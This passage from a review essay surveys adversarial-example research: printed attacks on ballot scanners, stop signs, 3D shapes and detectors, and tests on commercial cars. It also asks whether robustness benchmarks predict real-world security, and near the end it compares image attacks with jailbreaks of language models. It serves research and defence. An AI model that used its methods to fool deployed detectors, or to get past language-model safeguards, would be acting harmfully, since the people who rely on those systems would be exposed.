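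In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026), printing and scanning raised accuracy by 4 percentage points under APGD, a white-box attack, and by 39.6 points under Square Attack, which uses only the classifier's outputs. Square Attack normally stops once the classifier's answer changes, so its examples probably only just fool the classifier, and a slight distortion is enough to undo them. Some classifiers correctly classified every printed example from output-only attacks, but all the classifiers had some weakness to printed transfer attacks.

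Ballots are easier to attack than road signs because the page is flat and the scanner lights it from a fixed distance, whereas cameras view road signs in changing light and from varying distances.

### Classifiers and detectors

Ivan Evtimov and other researchers made stop signs, some covered with posters and some with stickers, that fooled sign classifiers from several distances and from a moving car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues returned to road signs later in 2017 with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran YOLO and a second detector, Faster R-CNN, on the Evtimov team's pictures and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones.

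Lu and colleagues blamed the cropping. Evtimov's team had cropped each sign from the picture and resized it to 32×32 pixels before classifying it, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to locate the sign first, and its boxes are imprecise, so the pattern's position within the box varies. They add that a classifier for neatly cropped road signs is useful only as part of a detector.

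This objection to the experiment is sound, but the word "currently" in their title was justified, because a later attack did fool a detector. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which a vehicle approached a printed stop sign from 50 metres away and its detector failed on the sign at 25 and 20 metres. The attack targeted only the detector, and a second network in the same vehicle, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found the sign at those distances.

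Researchers also continue to test sign classifiers alone, often on very few objects. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests four networks on photographs of a real speed limit sign with two printed bars stuck over about 19% of it, taken from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. The ordinary networks classified the sign correctly in 6 of the 16 combinations of network and distance, and the same networks with the proposed defence did so in 12. Since all 16 cases use the same sign and the same four photographs, this is weaker evidence than 16 separate signs would give. The attacker also had no access to the networks under test.

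### Printing and rescanning a shape

Most point-cloud attacks produce a list of altered coordinates. In *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020) produced printable objects instead. They altered ModelNet40 shapes to fool PointNet++, keeping each point close to its neighbours, and rebuilt a closed surface through the points. They then resampled that surface both at the points nearest to the altered ones, which no scanner would do, and at random points.

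The table averages their results over six kinds of object, for the version of PointNet++ that takes 1,024 points.

| What PointNet++ received | Any wrong label | One wrong label picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| The altered points themselves | 99.9% | 71.7% |
| Rebuilt surface, nearest points | 95.3% | 60.8% |
| Rebuilt surface, random points | 50.2% | 6.8% |

Rebuilding the surface reduces the attack's success only slightly, but sampling new points from it halves the success rate, and reduces it almost to zero when the attacker wants a particular label. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the attack relies on clusters of points in vulnerable places, which random sampling breaks up. Success also varied widely between shapes. With randomly sampled points, the attack succeeded on 92.5% of bottles but only 15.6% of monitors.

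Tsai and colleagues printed ten altered objects and scanned them, and seven still fooled the network. Ten objects are too few to show whether fabrication helps or harms the attack, since seven successes are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. Most of the failures were complex objects whose scans had lost many points, and the scanner also had trouble with the insides of bowls and cups. They report no scans of unaltered prints, so scanning alone may have caused some of the network's errors. Even without an attack, PointNet++ trained on CAD models correctly labelled fewer than half of Uy and colleagues' scanned objects.

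Miao, Dong and colleagues altered the CAD mesh directly in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (NeurIPS 2022), so they did not have to rebuild the surface. They penalised changes in the mesh's curvature, which keeps the object smooth enough to print and scan. They also required the classifier to output one particular wrong label, which scanning errors alone would rarely produce.

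They compared EOT with their own variant, MaxOT, which searches for a varied set of the transformations that most hinder the attack and optimises the shape to fool the classifier despite them. They then printed and scanned 50 objects for each method.

| Method, against PointNet | Simulated, with rotations | Printed and scanned |
|---|---|---|
| EOT | 76.20% | 72.36% |
| MaxOT | 82.50% | 80.12% |

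Printing and scanning lowered the attacks' success rates by only 2 to 4 points, but the rates before fabrication already reflected much of what happens to a real object, including rotation. Without rotations, the basic attack had succeeded 98.45% of the time on freshly sampled points, so rotation lowered its success rate more than printing and scanning did. With 50 objects per method, chance alone could produce a gap of 8 points, so the physical results can't establish that MaxOT beats EOT.

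Both teams used the same model of desktop scanner, which scans a small object from all sides at close range. Their results therefore don't cover a robot that sees one side of a chair across a room, or a car whose LiDAR returns a few dozen points from an object.

### APRICOT and REAP

Experiments that use different printers, cameras and objects are hard to compare. Two datasets are meant to solve this problem for patches, which are printed stickers that can look like anything and are limited in size rather than in how much they change each pixel. Both datasets test object detectors, so they provide evidence about how attacks survive sensing, but not about how robust image classifiers are.

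*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) is a fixed set of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, each about 25 cm across. The patches were meant to make a detector report an object that isn't there, such as an apple or a person. Twenty volunteers took the photographs with their phones in public places, choosing the distance, angle and light. For comparison, the researchers also pasted the patches digitally into ordinary photographs. The table gives the share of patches that worked against the detector they were made for.

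| Detector | Intended object, pasted | Intended object, photographed | Any object, pasted | Any object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Part of this drop comes from size, because pasted patches filled 5% to 25% of the picture and photographed ones usually filled about 2%. Among patches that filled less than a tenth of the picture, those made for Faster R-CNN produced the intended object 7% of the time when pasted and 15% when photographed. They produced any object, intended or not, 80% of the time when pasted and 41% when photographed. The camera may therefore have weakened the patches too, but the photographed ones were mostly smaller even in this group.

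The columns for any object probably overstate the attack. Square patches were often classified as kites and round ones as doughnuts, and a harmless colourful sticker might be too. For this reason, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), which studies stickers meant to mislead systems that look down at vehicles, recommends comparing each patch with a control of the same size. Its physical test used two die-cast model vehicles. The simulated success rate was 12.1% and the upper bound from the photographs was 13.3%, so the sample was too small to show whether simulated and physical success rates differ.

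APRICOT lets researchers compare defences on the same real photographs, but they can't adapt the patches to a new detector or defence without printing and photographing new ones. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, made the opposite choice. REAP contains 14,651 real signs in street photographs, and a program draws any new patch onto each sign with the right perspective and lighting. To match the light, it computes

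relit patch = α · patch + β

where α and β are a contrast and a brightness estimated from the sign in the photograph. The sign, its surroundings and the camera position stay fixed, while the attacker can design a new patch for each detector.

Hingun and colleagues compared REAP with a simpler test common in earlier papers, which puts a drawing of a sign on random backgrounds and rotates it by up to 15 degrees. The table gives attack success rates for Faster R-CNN on a version of REAP that groups the signs into 11 classes by shape and size.

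| Patch | Simple test | REAP | Simple test, after adversarial training | REAP, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 inches | 73.1% | 39.2% | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| 10×20 inches | 88.3% | 56.1% | 77.3% | 23.5% |
| Two of 10×20 inches | 99.6% | 82.0% | 98.8% | 53.6% |

The simple test overestimated the success of every attack and ranked the kinds of sign differently by how easy they were to attack. Lighting mattered more than perspective. Leaving out the lighting step raised the attack success rate by 14 percentage points for the Faster R-CNN detector and 23 for the YOLOF detector.

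Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed. Their results support this more for the smallest patch than for the largest, which still succeeded on 82% of signs. They also tentatively call adversarial training effective, though one adversarially trained detector found signs more reliably with a patch than without one. They suspect that this detector overfit to the training patches.

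REAP draws patches onto images instead of printing them. To check its realism, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a real patch, and compared the corner positions and pixel values of the real patches with those of drawn ones. This comparison doesn't establish that a real patch would fool a detector as often as a drawn one. *AdvScene* (2026) still describes the evaluation of physical attacks as limited and argues for more systematic tests in whole scenes.

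### Signs and commercial cars

A car acts on a series of camera frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) evaluates five attacks that hid stop signs from detectors about 45% of the time on average. None of them made the complete driving system run a stop sign at any speed common on roads with stop signs. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one detector still found it in 90.4% of frames under attack, often enough for the car to keep track of it.

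*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) tested four commercially available car models, unnamed but from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The researchers used printed stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Because the cars' software is secret, they used transfer attacks, computing the stickers on public detectors and then testing them on the cars' complete detection systems.

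The study tested 30 combinations of sign, attack, public detector and car. The sticker hid the sign every time in two combinations and had no effect in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the average success rate for transfer between research models was 51.6%. Poor reproduction of the attacks is unlikely to explain the difference, because the three reproduced attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time in the original papers' own setups, close to or above the published rates.

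Wang and colleagues found another likely cause, which is that once a car detects a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has passed it, however long that takes. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack succeeds at each with an independent probability of 90%, it keeps the sign hidden throughout only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the time. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, some attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded 6.6% of the time or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

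Real attempts are not independent, because successive frames look alike and a sticker that works in one will often work in the next. That may be how two combinations reached 100%. For the same reason, we can't predict what a car will do from the average success rate per frame unless we also know the distances at which the failures occur.

The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. If each of 20 independent attempts had a 10% chance of causing one, the attack would succeed 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues proved that hiding a sign from a system with this memory is never easier than faking one, but they tested only hiding attacks on the four cars.

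## Whether benchmark robustness predicts robustness in use

The stickers that hid signs so well in published experiments mostly failed on commercial cars, so an attack's score can be a poor guide to its effect in use. A classifier's robustness score has the same problem. Suppose a network scores 74% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and someone concludes that it will classify at least 74% of its inputs correctly in use, even with an attacker present. That conclusion depends on three premises:

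1. The attack found the worst change within the budget.
2. The changes that occur in use lie within the budget.
3. The test images resemble the inputs in use.

Someone who only has to choose between two networks doesn't need the 74% to carry over. A different premise is enough:

4. The network that scores higher on the benchmark is also the more robust one in use.

### The worst change within the budget

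Nobody can measure exactly how accurate a large network is under the worst changes an attacker could make to its inputs. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) notes that finding the worst change is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. By then, three papers had together shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their designers had reported.

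Image benchmarks have become more dependable. Their scores are now fairly reliable for adversarially trained networks such as Mądry and colleagues', whose score later attacks have barely lowered. Benchmark scores are much less reliable for defences that hide their gradients, and for point-cloud classifiers, which have no standard set of attacks.

### Ten per cent brighter

Premise 2 fails even for ordinary changes. Suppose better light raises every pixel value in a photograph by 10%. A pixel of value 200 becomes 220, a change of 20 levels, but the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows only 8. Any pixel value above 80 changes by more than that, and one such pixel puts the whole image outside the budget. If all 3,072 values in an image were 200, the change would also have an L2 size of √3072 × 20/255, or about 4.3, almost nine times the L2 budget of 0.5.

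A network may well classify a brightened picture correctly, but its robust accuracy is not evidence that it will. The same is true of a picture shifted sideways by one pixel, a change that Gilmer and colleagues describe as subtle to a person but large by any of the usual distance measures.

They also attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network with changes larger than its L∞ budget of 0.3, within which nobody had broken it. One attack changed only background pixels more than two steps away from the strokes, which left the digit readable but reduced accuracy to 0%. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the image at a random angle and found an error after a median of six tries.

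*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ran the same kind of test on 706 robust networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using six attacks that their training had not covered. For CIFAR-10 networks trained against L∞ attacks, these were an L∞ attack with a larger budget of 12/255, an L2 attack, and four attacks without a norm limit, which shift colours, bend the picture slightly, or keep the change small by a measure of perceived similarity. These networks' accuracy was on average 18 points lower than under the attack they had trained for. For networks trained against L2 attacks, it was 42 points lower. Robustness within a norm budget also correlated poorly with robustness to the four attacks without a norm limit.

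One response is to keep searching for a worst case, but among natural variations such as changes in the weather. Robey proposes learning a model of this variation from example images and training the classifier against the worst variation the model can produce. The test then covers more relevant changes, but it also depends on how accurately the learned model reproduces them.

### New photographs of the same classes

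The easiest way to check premise 3 is to collect a new test set using the original procedures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes an attempt to do this closely for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images sampled about a decade after the originals, according to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024). Classifiers were less accurate on it, but their ranking stayed almost exactly the same. People do about equally well on both sets, so the new images are not simply harder to recognise.

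These losses occurred without any attacker. Li and colleagues also attacked the unfamiliar images, within the usual budget. For both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used four alternative test sets and the 15 common corruptions at five severities. Average robust accuracy fell by 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against L∞ attacks, 20 for those trained against L2 attacks, and 27 for ImageNet networks. They extrapolate that existing methods could reach at most 43% robust accuracy on the shifted versions of ImageNet.

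Most of these images are still photographs like those found on the web. Premise 3 is even weaker for 3D shapes, because a network trained on CAD models can lose about half its accuracy on scanned objects even without an attack.

### 204 networks without an attacker

The 74% therefore doesn't carry over, but the ranking might. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks in 213 conditions. Of these networks, 78 had ordinary training and 86 had some measure meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training or special distortions of the training images. The synthetic conditions used existing pictures altered by corruptions, changes of artistic style or PGD attacks. The natural conditions used unaltered photographs from sources such as ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and videos.

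Comparing accuracy on the new photographs directly would be misleading, because networks that do better on ImageNet nearly always do better elsewhere too. Among the 78 ordinary networks, ImageNet accuracy predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly, with an r² that rounds to 1.00. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a line to these networks and measured how far above it each of the others lay. They call this distance effective robustness:

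ρ = a₂ − β(a₁), where logit β(a₁) = w · logit(a₁) + b

Here a₁ is a network's accuracy on the standard test, a₂ is its accuracy on the new photographs, and β(a₁) is the accuracy that the line predicts. The logit of a share p is log(p / (1 − p)), and w and b come from the fit. If ordinary networks that score 76% on ImageNet typically score 64% on the new photographs, a network that scores 76% on ImageNet and 66% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of 2 points.

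A defence can raise effective robustness while making a network less accurate on both the standard test and the new photographs. Suppose it lowers standard accuracy from 76% to 66% and accuracy on the new photographs from 64% to 60%. If the line predicts 53% on the new photographs for a network with 66% standard accuracy, the defended network's effective robustness is 7 points, even though its accuracy on those photographs fell by 4 points. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy relative robustness, and argue that a useful defence should improve both measures.

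Effective robustness to attacks had almost no correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For corruptions, the correlation was 0.24.

Adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy than expected under one kind of natural change, the differences between neighbouring video frames that look alike to a person. Taori and colleagues scored each network on the frame it handled worst in each group of such frames. The adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. But the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points, meaning that an ordinary ResNet-50 got more of the worst frames right.

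Adversarial training succeeded more clearly on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to fine detail, which may be the main difference between a photograph and a painting.

Training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped across several natural shifts, and it helped only slightly. A network trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, whereas the line predicted 8.6. This comparison should be interpreted with care because the line depends on the training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits one line to networks trained on ImageNet and another to networks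 trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of web photographs.

### The same ranking under attack

Taori and colleagues' natural tests involve no attacker, so they can't show which network does best when someone attacks a new photograph. Accuracy on clean images can't show this either. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) notes that L∞ robustness doesn't follow the linear trend found under natural shifts, because ordinary networks have almost no L∞ robustness, however accurate they are.

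Among networks with some robustness, Li and colleagues found a strong linear relation between robust accuracy on the benchmark and robust accuracy on shifted images. Croce and colleagues had seen such a relation before, but according to OODRobustBench's project page, their evidence covered only three shifts of CIFAR-10 and 39 networks. The table lists six CIFAR-10 defences, using Li and colleagues' abbreviations. The last column ranks them by the average of the previous two columns.

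| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, benchmark | Benchmark rank | Robust accuracy, shifted images | Accuracy, six other attacks | Rank on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 93.2% | 70.7% | 1 | 44.4% | 35.8% | 2 |
| AS | 95.2% | 69.5% | 2 | 43.3% | 46.7% | 1 |
| HAT | 88.1% | 60.9% | 22 | 35.1% | 30.2% | 57 |
| AWP | 88.2% | 60.1% | 26 | 38.2% | 31.3% | 27 |
| HE | 85.1% | 53.8% | 70 | 32.4% | 46.2% | 3 |
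| FBF | 83.3% | 43.3% | 111 | 25.3% | 24.8% | 112 |

A large lead on the benchmark shrinks under other conditions but does not disappear. BDM leads FBF by 27 points on the benchmark, 19 on shifted images and 11 under the other attacks. Small leads are unreliable. HAT beats AWP by 0.8 points on the benchmark but trails it by 3.1 on shifted images, largely because HAT's robust accuracy falls sharply on noisy images. Gaussian noise lowered it by 46 points, compared with an average of 9.

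HE's jump from 70th to third comes entirely from the six other attacks. On new images, it does about as well as its benchmark score suggests. HE may really resist these attacks better, or they may be too weak against this network, which would bring premise 1 back into doubt. Researchers have tested these attacks on far fewer defences than they have tested AutoAttack on.

Averages over many conditions can also hide changes in how networks rank. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that one network's advantage over another may disappear when the same shift becomes slightly stronger. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that rankings can change with the strength of a shift, and confirmed this on ImageNet-C with seven levels of contrast.

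Some current papers report attacks on shifted images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) runs 20-step PGD on corrupted and naturally shifted images, and its method has the highest accuracy under attack on every shift. It tests corruptions only at the highest severity, with 1,000 images per corruption type. PGD is also a weaker test than AutoAttack, so these results support the ranking of methods more than the exact scores.

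### What real attackers do

Critics think that work on the last two premises does not address the biggest problem, which is that real attackers have no reason to stay within the perturbation budget. Gilmer and colleagues examined more than fifty defence papers in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to work this way and found none.

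Attackers usually have much more freedom than benchmarks allow. People who illegally stream a boxing match have to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but they can crop the picture because their viewers will put up with it. Spammers who put their text in an image make the image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle.

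An attacker may not need to alter any images. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier makes a mistake. Robust networks are more exposed to this attack because they make more mistakes on clean images. Bunzel lists 99.50% as the best clean accuracy of any ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The most accurate L∞-robust network reaches 95.23%. On average, the attacker would need about 200 random images to find an error in the first network and about 21 in the second.

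Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with this argument in a section of his own. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. He would weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy by how often an attacker is likely to be present. In one comparison he cites, the break-even point is an attacker being present 7.1% of the time.

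Gilmer and colleagues argued mostly from plausible cases. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. A security company then gave them data from its detector for phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined some of the rest and found that they used tricks known for decades.

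Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in evading a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, but for these teams skilled people's time seems to have mattered at least as much. Attackers also face more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. Most attacks fail at the upper layers, which don't necessarily use machine learning.

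Later studies of phishing mostly support this. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed 470 people a set of web pages, including real phishing pages that had evaded the company's detector with tricks such as blurry logos. People spotted these more easily than ordinary phishing pages. Among pages that the researchers had altered themselves, people noticed typing errors but tended to overlook a new background, even though it changes far more pixels. The size of the change in pixel values evidently does not determine whether a person notices an attack.

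Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages and found their performance 20.7% lower than on curated data. They inspected 6,000 failures by hand and found that many attackers had used simple methods, such as removing the logo that the detector looked for. Even if criminals have these easier options, detectors are also vulnerable to small calculated perturbations, which fooled them when the researchers applied them to logos and transferred from one detector to another.

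This evidence comes mainly from phishing and spam, and sign or shape classifiers may attract different attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients, because a successful attack of that kind might leave no recognisable trace. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their finding that there is no concrete evidence of such an attack on systems that detect network intrusions.

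### The case for a small, exact budget

Researchers who defend small perturbation budgets mostly agree that these budgets don't describe real attackers. They treat the budget as a controlled experiment. A small enough change generally leaves the correct label in place, so a program can create and score millions of test cases without anyone relabelling the images. About 7% of CIFAR-10 images do change their apparent class under a strong attack on the leading network, but the assumption is accurate enough for comparing defences.

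If a real attacker can make every change within the benchmark's perturbation budget and more, accuracy against that attacker can't be higher than robust accuracy on the same images. A classifier that scores poorly on the benchmark will therefore also do poorly against this attacker, though one that scores well may still fail. This reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker who has to print a sticker, because they can't make most of the changes within the budget.

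Carlini and colleagues add a reason to study adversarial robustness that doesn't involve crime. Small changes to an input can often reduce a network to guessing while hardly affecting people, even when the network normally classifies better than they do. Carlini and colleagues infer that networks and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways, and they treat robustness as a measure of progress separate from accuracy. Taori and colleagues also say their results are no reason to stop research on adversarial examples, which they call a genuine security problem.

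Without an exact budget, the threat model is vaguer, and *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how serious the resulting problems can be. The paper compares image classification with jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model past its safeguards.

| Question | Image classifier | Jailbreak of a language model |
|---|---|---|
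| What counts as success? | a wrong label | a "harmful" answer, with no formal definition |
| What may the attacker do? | change each pixel by up to 8/255, for example | write any text, and in some studies retrain the model |
| How do researchers find strong attacks? | by following gradients | often by hand, because people still beat automated searches |
| Who scores the result? | a comparison with the label | often another language model |
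| Can others repeat the test? | yes, on a published network | often not, because companies update models without notice |

Using another model to score answers introduces errors of its own. Many of these judge models count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge model can score almost perfectly and still let through harmful answers that the judge model fails to detect.

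Rando and colleagues point out that robustness to small changes remains largely unsolved after a decade, even though it is the easy case. They argue that if researchers can't make progress on a problem with exact rules, there is little hope for newer, vaguer problems. They also report the opposite view, that these problems look harder only because researchers are finally working on real security.

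The two sides disagree mainly about whether progress on the small problem carries over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow and his co-authors originally hoped it would, but that the best solutions train directly on the metric and seem not to work against other threats. Li and colleagues' results partly support both sides, because progress carried over fairly well to new images under the same kind of attack but poorly to attacks that aren't limited by a norm.

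### Uses that each side would accept

Gilmer and colleagues would accept a robustness score as a basic research result if the paper gives a reason for the test other than security. For the score to count as evidence of security, they would want the designers to name a real system whose attackers stay within the test's attack budget, and to justify any loss of clean accuracy. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common, but they would judge a defence by what it costs both the attacker and the defender.

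Carlini, Rando and their co-authors would use the score to compare defences under identical rules, reject those that fail, and track progress over the years. Rando and colleagues ask researchers to state in every paper whether it is about real security or scientific understanding, so that readers can judge it accordingly. Neither side's case supports reading 74% as the share of correct answers to expect in use.

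Someone choosing a network needs to know how its inputs will change in use. For new photographs without an attacker, clean accuracy is a better guide than robust accuracy. If attackers can make small edits to image files, robust accuracy ranks adversarially trained networks reasonably well, provided their scores differ by more than a percentage point or two. If attackers can remove a logo or cover a sign, the person choosing has to test the network against those specific changes.
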